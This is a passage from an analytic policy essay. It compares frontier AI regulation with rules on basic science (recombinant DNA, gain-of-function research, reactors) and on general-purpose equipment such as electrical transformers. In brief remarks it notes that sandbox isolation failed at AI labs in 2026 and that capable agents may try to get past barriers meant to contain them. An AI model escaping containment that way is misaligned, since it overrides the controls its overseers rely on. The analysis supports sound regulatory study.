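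But all R&D involves experiments and surprises. The manual counts the first three phases of clinical drug trials as R&D, and the company running them does not know whether its drug will work. Nobody would call a late-stage trial basic research for that reason.

The generality of these models is a better argument for calling their training basic research, but training a general-purpose model can still be experimental development. The definition of basic research excludes work with a "particular" application in view, and the developer of a general-purpose model may have none in mind. The manual also treats a wide range of possible uses as a sign of more fundamental research. But experimental development requires a new or improved product or process, and a developer can intend to sell a product without knowing what every customer will do with it.

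Appenzeller's plea for "the scientists and researchers" is mainly about small companies. He describes startups of perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. They spend much of their investors' money on computing power, he says, and writing an impact report would slow them down substantially. He adds that a couple of PhD students sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would consider frontier.

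A team that takes $100 million from venture capitalists to build a product is doing development, even though its members are researchers by training. The burden on small teams is a reason to consider lighter duties for them, whether or not their work is basic research.

The label "basic research" therefore fits the university study, much interpretability work and some academic research on agents, but not a commercial frontier training run or a company's use of a model to build its next product. Rules on frontier models are mainly meant to cover large commercial projects like these.

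The overlap in techniques still matters when legislators draft a rule. A law regulating everyone who uses reinforcement learning, for example, would cover the university group as well as the company. Legislators need some way to separate the two, and the EU's AI Act shows how difficult that can be.

### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The Act, as adopted in 2024, has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. It also covers commercial work, and it stops applying near the point where Appenzeller would like regulation to start.

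The Act does not define scientific R&D. Apollo Research infers a narrow meaning from the Act's contrast between scientific and "product-oriented" work, and from EU chemicals law, where the term covers controlled work at laboratory scale. It suggests that models built for interpretability research might qualify, as might a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. Apollo accepts that the Commission could choose a broader meaning that covers projects as large as CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Even then, a model that a company uses for product-oriented R&D would not qualify.

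EU data protection law is more favorable to companies. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) describes new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board that allow scientific research to have commercial aims. The board lists six factors, including a systematic method, independent researchers, and verifiable results that are open to scrutiny, normally through peer review. A commercial lab might meet several of them, though secrecy would count against it. But these guidelines interpret a different law, and Apollo's narrower reading is more convincing because the AI Act explicitly contrasts research with product-oriented work.

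The exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Letting an agent practise on live websites might count as such testing, although the Act defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Under Recital 25, an ordinary AI system is not exempt merely because scientists use it in their research.

Apollo reads Article 2(8) as leaving pre-training and post-training outside the Act until the developer deploys the model. Yet the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a guide to the Commission's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI), states that developers' duties apply from the start of pre-training. The two views are compatible if the duties apply only to developers who go on to market the model. A company that trained a model and then abandoned it would have no duties, while a company preparing a release would have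 to meet them from the start of pre-training.

A company cannot necessarily avoid the EU's AI Act by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that helps build a commercial successor might meet that description. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

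Academics worry instead that the exemptions protect them too little. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that AI researchers routinely post their models on sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, and that major conferences encourage it. Article 2(6) protects a model that researchers put into service for science, but it does not mention publication. Under the Act, releasing a model for free can count as placing it on the market. A university group that uploads a model might therefore take on duties written for companies, with fines of up to €15 million for breaking some of the rules on high-risk systems.

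Wernick and Meding's reading can be challenged. Under the Act, supplying a model counts only if done "in the course of a commercial activity", and EU guidance on product law excludes occasional supply by charities and hobbyists. A recital also excludes people who develop general-purpose models for scientific purposes. Wernick and Meding reply that recitals are not binding and that "commercial activity" can include professional work by non-profit bodies. The Act's compute thresholds exempt most academic projects from the heaviest duties on general-purpose models. But the lowest threshold corresponds, according to the Commission, to a model with about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, and a well-funded university could build one.

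By January 2026, researchers and companies were asking the Commission to clarify the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish, perhaps with a label marking their models as research not yet compliant with the Act. They also want safeguards against companies using that route for commercial products, and they do not want the Act repealed. Their proposal would meet the fair part of Appenzeller's plea without exempting commercial frontier training.

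## How basic science is regulated

Even if training a frontier model were basic research, the argument for regulating only uses would still need the premise that the law regulates only the applications of basic research. The Weird Things blog post *why regulating a.i. should have nothing to do with a.i. itself* disputes this premise, pointing out that nuclear scientists have to follow safety procedures and medical researchers need their subjects' consent. The blogger still wants AI rules to target uses, arguing that rules on the technology itself would have lawmakers deciding which mathematics is acceptable. So a person can reject the premise and still support regulating only uses, but can't cite the regulation of science as a precedent.

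The table covers six sets of rules, five American and one British, that apply to research people do purely for knowledge. NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

| Field | What triggers the rule | Who decides | What the researcher must do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US) | Work with altered genetic material at an institution that takes NIH money | A committee at the institution, with NIH for the riskiest work | Work at the assigned containment level and report accidents | Loss of NIH funding |
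| Gain-of-function research (US) | A federally funded project that could make a biological agent more dangerous | The institution, a federal review body, then the funding agency | Declare the risk in writing, plan against it, and stop if it appears | Loss of funding and exclusion for up to five years |
| Select agents (US) | Possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | The health or agriculture department | Register, pass a background check, secure the laboratory | Fines or prison |
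| Human subjects (US) | Federally funded research on people, or a trial of a new drug | An ethics board | Obtain approval and, in most studies, informed consent | Suspension of the research, loss of funding |
| Human embryos (UK) | Creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body | A national licensing authority | Hold a licence and stop by day 14 | Up to ten years in prison |
| Research reactors (US) | Owning or operating a reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Hold a licence, employ licensed operators, accept inspections | Fines or loss of the licence |

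### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he dropped the plan. He told the reporter of Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" to learn, about two years later, that other laboratories wanted to try similar experiments.

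In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards: giving bacteria new drug resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal tumour viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Nobody had the legal power to enforce this. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

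The promised conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media. The organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants argued over it section by section and voted on amendments by a show of hands.

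An overwhelming majority of the participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the research could go ahead under conditions that minimized the risk. Almost everyone accepted that containment had to be designed into each experiment. Physical containment means equipment and buildings that keep organisms in, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Biological containment means using organisms that would die outside the laboratory. Some participants spent their free time designing safer bacteria, and Berg and colleagues thought these unscheduled workshops helped produce the agreement.

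The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet. There was no product or industry for a use-based rule to cover, and the scientists restricted the experiments instead.

NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice, P2 limited who could enter, P3 added safety cabinets and controlled airflow, and P4 required an isolated facility with airlocks and sealed cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals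 or people to confirm this.

Researchers looked up a planned experiment to find the combination of containment levels it required. Cloning random fragments of human DNA, for example, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including deliberate release into the environment. Each institution needed a committee to check its laboratories, and a scientist who ignored the rules could lose NIH funding.

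The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that had no NIH funding to lose. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to industry but passed none of them, and companies complied voluntarily. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made compliance with the guidelines a legal requirement, regardless of who paid for the research.

NIH soon began to relax the guidelines. Its own scientists had tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and trying to infect mice with the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

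Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research under these rules. Either the containment worked or the experiments were never very dangerous. The polyoma tests suggest that at least some of them were not very dangerous. The rules let researchers find this out before thousands of laboratories had taken up the technique.

The containment rules also slowed people down. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene but had no P4, or maximum-containment, laboratory. The team flew to one at Porton Down in England, where contamination with stray rat DNA ruined the experiment. Scientists working with the startup Genentech avoided the strictest containment by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and they produced human insulin that year. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole exercise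 had been a mistake.

The guidelines still apply. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes them as covering "basic and clinical research", so the rule-makers saw no conflict between calling an experiment basic and regulating it. Institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days, and must immediately report a spill in a high-containment laboratory that might have exposed someone, even if nobody is known to be ill.

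In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified germs and toxins. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it would also reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time (NIH, 2026).

### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve or to design vaccines. The public argument began in 2011, when two teams announced that they had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air.

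In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to pause. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework under which a panel with expertise in virology, security, ethics and law would examine such proposals before the department funded them. The panel examined only a few, partly because officials first had to decide that a project qualified.

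The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. In June 2025, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and suspended the rest, including unfunded collaborations, according to a notice quoted on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. The deadline for the new policy passed in September. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

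The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making an agent more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's effect and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might produce such an outcome counts as potential gain-of-function research, which an agency can fund after review.

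Suppose a university virologist wants to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammalian cells. Before applying, she has to decide whether the project might produce any of the seven outcomes and sign a statement of her decision. If it might, she and a review group of at least five experts at her university write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested, they then write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the prohibited kind. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

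The researcher's duties continue after she receives the grant. If the virus unexpectedly gains a dangerous property, she must stop work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report the change, she and her university could lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The U.S. Government policy also lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered no. Compliance becomes a condition of payment, so an institution that certifies falsely could face fraud claims.

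ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's page about the policy, says that officials do not intend to impede basic or applied research. But the policy has no exemption for basic research. The prohibition depends on what an experiment could produce, so a scientist who alters a virus out of curiosity faces the same prohibition as one developing a drug.

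By mid-November 2026, little of this was in operation. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes, still listed NIH's own guidance as awaited and the projects flagged in 2025 as paused. It also listed the draft biosafety policy as under consideration.

Microbiologists have criticised both the prohibition and its wording. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wants the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague language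 will cause confusion.

The vagueness comes partly from a deliberate choice. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one looks at the possible consequences of the work. A researcher can check a list in a minute, but a list omits any organism that nobody has made yet. Judging consequences covers new organisms, but scientists must then predict the results their experiments are meant to discover.

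Nobody can show that the pauses prevented a pandemic, because nobody knows what the paused experiments would have produced. The evidence is better that laboratory work on pathogens can harm people who never chose to take part. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS in the laboratory and the infection spread to other people, one of whom died. According to a history in the *BMJ*, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, laboratory leaks are not uncommon. This evidence supports having rules on dangerous experiments, but it doesn't show that the American rules are well designed.

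### Select agents, human subjects, embryos and reactors

Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, such as Ebola virus and ricin. Since 2002 a laboratory has had to register before it can hold one, whether its funding is public or private. Staff with access go through an FBI security check, and the laboratory must keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release. A researcher at Texas A&M University still caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, but registration gave federal officials the power to stop all select-agent work there in 2007, after the university failed to report the infection promptly. The university paid $1 million to settle the case.

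American rules on human subjects grew out of a government study in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, officials watched syphilis progress in about 400 Black men and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became available. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring ethics boards to review research on people. The boards also review basic research, and the NIH has a category for "basic experimental studies with humans", according to Harvard Medical School.

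A board would reject the Tuskegee study today, but boards make mistakes. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died at Johns Hopkins University after inhaling a chemical in a study of how normal lungs keep their airways open. The university's board had approved the study. In response, federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

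Reviewers can also obstruct work that carries hardly any risk. Doctors in Michigan had cut bloodstream infections in intensive care units with a short checklist that included washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. In 2007 federal officials objected that the researchers studying the results lacked proper ethics review and consent. Data collection stopped, and officials let the work continue only after a public outcry.

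In the United Kingdom, anyone who wants to study human embryos outside the body needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. No licence can allow research beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, whichever comes first. Working without a licence or continuing past the limit is a crime. The authority does approve basic research. In 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan's team in London to edit genes in embryos to learn what those genes do in the first days of life.

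For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. Many pregnancies fail just after day 14, and scientists who want to know why would like to grow embryos for longer. In late 2024 the authority itself proposed a limit of 28 days, which would need an act of Parliament.

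Research reactors, mostly at universities, are used to produce neutrons for experiments and to train students. Anyone operating one needs a federal licence, but in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 Congress told the regulator to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as safety and security require, and to leave room for widespread and diverse research. The regulator still reviews each reactor's design, examines its operators and inspects the site.

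The need for this became clear in February 2021, when a badly secured fuel element overheated and partly melted in a government research reactor in Maryland. Monitors detected radiation, the reactor shut down, and nobody received a dose above the legal limit. The regulator did not allow a restart until March 2023, so scientists lost one of the country's main sources of neutrons for two years. Regulation greatly disrupted research in this case, but it did so after a real accident. Congress's instruction is also a useful precedent for AI, because it shows that a government can require a licence and still regulate lightly.

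### Theory is mostly free, and hazardous experiments are not

A biologist can theorise freely about how a virus might become more contagious, but needs permission to use federal money to make that virus. A physicist needs a licence to build a reactor, but not to calculate how one would behave. In most of these cases, the law applies when a researcher handles something dangerous or does something to a person, even if no one has yet applied the results.

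The 2026 gain-of-function policy makes this distinction explicit. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will also monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

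Some rules on basic science exist for reasons other than physical danger. Parliament limited research on embryos because many people think embryos deserve moral respect, although an embryo in a dish does not threaten the public. An ethics board may review a questionnaire whose worst effect is embarrassment. Governments sometimes restrict information, such as secret nuclear data. The gain-of-function policy includes dangerous disclosures among the possible harms of an experiment, and researchers are expected to plan how they will share findings that could be dangerous.

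Some hazardous work also escapes regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) finds no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The select-agent programme is a partial exception, but federal policy otherwise generally does not cover privately funded research. A company could therefore fund an experiment that a university may not do with a federal grant, as long as the experiment uses no listed agents and no other law applies.

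The premise that society regulates only the applications of science is therefore false. Society seldom regulates ideas, but it often regulates experiments that could hurt someone. By that standard, a paper about a training algorithm would be exempt from regulation, but whether a training run would be exempt depends on what can happen during the run.

### Rules that depend on public money

Governments have often regulated science by attaching conditions to grants, which is quicker than passing a law and lets the funder change the terms as knowledge improves. NIH could relax its DNA guidelines within three years because it did not need Congress. The same method would do little to regulate frontier AI, because the companies that train it get their money from investors and customers.

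Officials have extended some conditions beyond the grant itself. A university that takes any money from NIH must apply the biosafety rules to all the work they cover, including projects that a company pays for. Under the U.S. Government policy of 2026, ignoring the policy's standards may affect an institution's eligibility for future federal contracts, even if it has no federal grants. That kind of threat might influence AI developers, several of whom have sold services to the Defense Department, though a company could still turn down the contract and carry on as before.

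A government generally needs a statute to bind everyone. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker*, the 2025 executive order called for a strategy within 180 days to govern dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. More than a year later, the new policy only provided for a working group to explore the options, and stated that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the position that way in November. If private laboratories can lawfully do work that the government considers too dangerous to fund, the gap comes from the legal method the government used and is weak evidence that anyone thinks private research deserves more freedom.

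The select-agent, embryo and reactor rules are therefore the better precedents for regulating frontier AI, since they apply regardless of who funds the work. Each covers something an inspector can identify: a listed organism, an embryo or a reactor.

### How AI training compares

A large training run, like a reactor, needs a costly site that a regulator can find and inspect. As with gain-of-function research, nobody can fully predict the result. Scaling laws predict a model's average error more reliably than they predict whether it will acquire a particular skill, such as breaking into computers. A rule based on expected consequences would be as vague for AI as it is for virology. The gain-of-function policy requires researchers to stop and report surprising results, and a developer could do the same if a half-trained model passed a test it was expected to fail.

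Model weights, like microbes, can spread once they escape. A developer can run a model on isolated computers, which is roughly equivalent to physical containment. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model is less harmful if someone steals it, which is roughly equivalent to biological containment. This is less dependable than weakening a bacterium, because anyone who has the weights can train the missing knowledge back in.

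Developing a model also differs from pathogen research in important ways. Stored weights are inert, so they can't infect a technician who makes a mistake, as a pathogen can. During pre-training, a model predicts text and needs no connection to the outside world, and the calculation doesn't endanger people near the data centre. This stage therefore looks much more like the computational biology that the 2026 policy permits than like work with a live virus. Supporters of use-only regulation can fairly cite that policy as a precedent.

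Biologists also understood the hazard better when they began. They knew that some viruses caused tumours and that some bacteria killed people, and they could feed altered bacteria to mice and count the infections. AI researchers can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they have no agreed list of dangerous models, and a test may miss an ability that a user later brings out. The history of the DNA guidelines suggests handling such uncertainty by starting with cautious rules and relaxing them as tests come back negative. That works only if someone runs the tests and has the authority to change the rules quickly.

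The comparison with computational biology becomes much weaker when a developer trains or tests an agent with working tools. A program that designs a virus cannot make one, so the law can still regulate the laboratory work needed to produce it. An agent that writes code to break into a computer may be able to run that code immediately. Only the isolation of the test environment can then prevent an attack, and such isolation failed several times at AI laboratories in 2026. Training of this kind is closer to an experiment with a live organism, and the precedents from science support containment rules for it even before anyone outside the company has used the model.

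## How electrical transformers and other general-purpose equipment are regulated

Perault also cites tools such as computers, hammers and internet protocols as precedents. Other opponents of model regulation add electric motors, databases and transistors. But manufacturers of such things do follow rules, and those rules show how far each comparison holds.

### Motors, hammers, protocols and transistors

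Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs an AI investment fund, compares a model to an electric motor. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047, he points out that a motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if the law made manufacturers liable for every harmful use of their motors, they would close down or make motors too small for most purposes. He concludes that developers should not be liable for whatever other people do with their models. In TIME that summer he went further, writing that it makes more sense to regulate a blender "rather than its motor".

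American law can regulate a motor regardless of what it will drive. The federal rule in eCFR's *Energy conservation standards and effective dates* set a minimum efficiency for each "general purpose electric motor" of 1 to 200 horsepower made between December 2010 and May 2016, whether the maker sold it alone or inside another machine. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, the current standards cover most industrial induction motors up to 500 horsepower, which drive pumps, fans and conveyors. Stricter standards follow in June 2027, and motor manufacturers helped to propose both sets. These rules don't cover a kitchen blender's motor, which is of a different type.

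Efficiency rules don't address the use of equipment in bombs, so they don't undercut Ng's argument about liability. But SB 1047 might not have had the effect he feared. The version that legislators passed required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, a lower standard than guaranteeing that nobody misuses a model.

Perault's hammer example supports a similar inference, that the law should punish the attacker and leave the toolmaker alone. The law does treat assaults this way, but if a badly hardened hammer head splinters and blinds a carpenter, the manufacturer may have to pay under ordinary product liability law. Several laws also regulate how companies build computers, so Perault's claim that "no single law" does is true only in a literal sense. American radio rules, for example, limit the interference a computer may emit, and its maker has to show compliance before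 selling it.

Internet protocols did develop without such rules, as Perault says. But a protocol is a published set of instructions, so it resembles a training algorithm more than a trained model. The freedom also left email users exposed to forgeries, because the original email protocol could not check who had sent a message, and engineers spent decades adding defences. A regulator in the 1980s would probably not have foreseen the problem, and the freedom may well have been worth the harm.

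In a 2023 statement quoted by Willison, the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that AI technology needs regulation no more "than databases or transistors". He compared limits on a model's size or training compute to limits on the number of transistors in electronics, and predicted that such limits would age badly. He inferred that size does not measure danger. Yet in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put a transistor count into its export rules. The department presumes that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, and one way to rebut the presumption is to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The threshold is higher for some chips in later years, so officials evidently agreed with Chollet that a fixed number would become outdated.

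*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes the point more generally, arguing that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. A law that demanded this of models would force developers to keep them private and offer the public only a narrow service. This is a good objection to any rule that requires a guarantee of harmlessness, but most equipment rules, including those for electrical transformers, require much less.

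### What an electrical transformer does

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of an alternating current. It has two coils of wire around a steel core. Current in one coil magnetises the core, first in one direction and then in the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. In an ideal transformer the voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns in the coils:

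V₂ / V₁ = N₂ / N₁

To bring 7,200 volts down to 240 for a house, the first coil needs 30 turns for every turn in the second.

Electrical transformers share only a name with the transformer behind most language models, a neural-network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. This architecture, the T in ChatGPT, calculates how strongly each part of a text relates to the others.

An electrical transformer has no end use of its own. It may supply power to a hospital ventilator or a counterfeiter's printer, and its maker cannot know which. In this respect, it is at least as general as Ng's motor.

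### Rules on making, installing and buying transformers

Manufacturers of distribution transformers, which make the last reduction in voltage before electricity reaches customers, have had to meet federal efficiency standards since 2007. The Department of Energy defines these transformers as having an input of at most 34,500 volts, an output of at most 600, and a capacity within a set range, regardless of the customer's purpose.

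The Department of Energy (2024) adopted stricter standards, which manufacturers must meet from 23 April 2029. In June 2026 it asked for evidence on whether those standards would harm national security, domestic manufacturing or the supply of materials. Utility Dive reports that most utilities and manufacturers wanted to keep the 2024 rule, although the association of investor-owned utilities asked for more time to comply. Companies had already invested in meeting it. The main dissenter was Cleveland-Cliffs, the only North American producer of the conventional steel used in transformer cores. It fears that the rule will push buyers towards a rival type of steel. By July the department had not changed the rule.

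Cleveland-Cliffs has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it identifies a real drawback of regulating design, which is that a standard can favour one material over another. A detailed rule on AI training could similarly favour one method and the companies already using it.

Congress went further with polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids that manufacturers used to cool and insulate some transformers. PCBs hardly burn, which made them attractive for indoor use, but they are toxic and persist for decades in soil and animals. A 1976 statute banned their manufacture, fully from 1979, but let owners keep using existing sealed transformers under certain conditions. In February 1981, a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, made a transformer leak PCBs, and soot containing PCBs and even more toxic by-products spread through the building. Nobody had misused the electricity,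 but the building stayed closed for 13 years.

Installation rules deal with the risk of fire. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, and states and cities adopt it as law. An oil-filled transformer inside a building must generally be in a fire-resistant vault, with devices that cut the current if it rises too high. Engineering organisations also publish technical standards for ratings, temperature limits and tests. These are mostly voluntary, but utilities write them into purchase contracts, so a manufacturer that ignored them would have few customers.

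Security rules apply mainly to the companies that own the grid. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Federal regulators then required the owners of critical substations to assess how vulnerable the sites were to attack and plan how to protect them.

In August 2026 President Trump extended the concern to manufacturers with an executive order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). It prohibits buying, importing or installing foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid if the Energy Secretary finds that the transaction poses specified risks. The equipment includes transformers, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026). Equipment is covered if a company with ties to certain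 foreign entities designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. Pillsbury (2026) adds that the Energy Department may also require owners to isolate or remove equipment already installed.

The order excludes local distribution, so it does not cover transformers on suburban utility poles. Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026) gives 24 December 2026 as the deadline for the implementing rules, which will supply the details. But it is already clear that officials can block a transformer because of who made it, before it has caused any harm. This resembles entity-based regulation of AI.

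### The equipment's own hazards

American law therefore regulates transformers before anyone misuses them. It sets requirements for their design and contents at the factory, and for their safety where electricians install them. Perault's premise is not true of all general-purpose tools, though it may be true of hammers and protocols.

These rules address only the hazards of the equipment itself: wasted energy, toxic coolant, fire and sabotage. Those hazards are the same whether the current runs a school or a casino. Ng is right that transformer makers are not held responsible for every use of electricity. If a counterfeiter's printer draws its power from a transformer down the street, the police pursue the counterfeiter, and nobody expects the manufacturer to have prevented the crime.

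Research on electromagnetism is also unregulated, like most theory in biology and nuclear physics. The federal standards apply to transformers "manufactured and distributed in commerce", so an engineer can publish a design without meeting them. A law on AI could likewise leave research unregulated and still require a company to secure its model's weights. The regulation of transformers is not a precedent for making the company pay for every fraudulent email that a customer writes with the model.

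The regulation of electrical transformers offers little guidance on an AI model that helps someone make a weapon. That harm requires a malicious user, but it also depends on what the developer supplied, and an electrical transformer makes no comparable contribution to a crime.

### Chemicals, food and aircraft

Explosive ingredients are a closer comparison for this kind of harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how other industries handle risks that arise after a product leaves its original maker. It focuses mainly on companies that modify someone else's model. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and another company may undo that training, deliberately or by accident.

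Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that bomb-makers also use. Under EU law, suppliers of such chemicals must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. They are not liable for every bomb made with their products. Ng's choice between holding a motor maker liable for everything and leaving it alone omits this middle course.

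Buyer checks can fail. Anders Breivik set up a farming business before his 2011 attacks in Norway so that his fertiliser purchases would look normal. Buyer checks are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights has no list of buyers to check. A company that sells access to a model could more easily vet customers who want to make significant modifications, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

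Food law places other duties on companies early in the supply chain. In the US, makers of food additives must label them with directions for keeping the amount in the finished food within safe limits. In the EU, each food business must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it sold to, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A similar rule for AI would require a company that modifies a model to record which model it started from and what it changed.

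Aviation regulators make whoever modifies an aircraft responsible for getting the change approved. An aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use. If another company wants to fit fuel-saving wingtips, it must test how they affect the whole aircraft to obtain a supplemental certificate. Small changes receive less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. Williams and colleagues suggest similar tiers for modified AI models.

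The tiers depend on someone correctly judging how big a change is. American regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a variant of an older aircraft without fully understanding its new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A change to a model can be just as hard to judge, since a little extra training can remove safeguards that took the original developer months to build.

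### Where the comparison with AI fails

A large transformer weighs many tonnes, and when the 2024 efficiency rule came out, even the smaller distribution type took 18 months or more to obtain. If a transformer design turns out to be dangerous, officials can find the units and order repairs, but they can't do this for an AI model once people have copied its weights. Copying does make testing easier for a regulator. Transformers vary slightly from unit to unit, so manufacturers have to test samples, whereas a single test of an AI model applies to every unaltered copy. However, any flaw the test misses is also present in all of those copies.

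Electrical transformers also don't choose their own actions, as AI agents do. A transformer may overheat or explode, but it won't look for another route when a switch blocks the current. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and may choose some that neither its developer nor its user intended. Regulators assume that a barrier that works on equipment today will work tomorrow, because the equipment isn't trying to get past it. A barrier around a capable agent needs to be tested against the agent's own attempts to do so.

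Engineers choose a transformer's voltage and capacity before it is built, print these ratings on a metal plate, and test whether the finished unit meets them. But developers discover an AI model's abilities only after training it, so an AI law modelled on equipment rules would have to include testing for abilities that nobody specified.

### Tests without a theory

Such testing may be less informative than it looks. Every transformer has two main losses. The core wastes a roughly constant amount of power, and the coils waste an amount that grows with the square of the load. If C is the core loss, W is the coil loss at full load, and L is the load as a fraction of full load, then:

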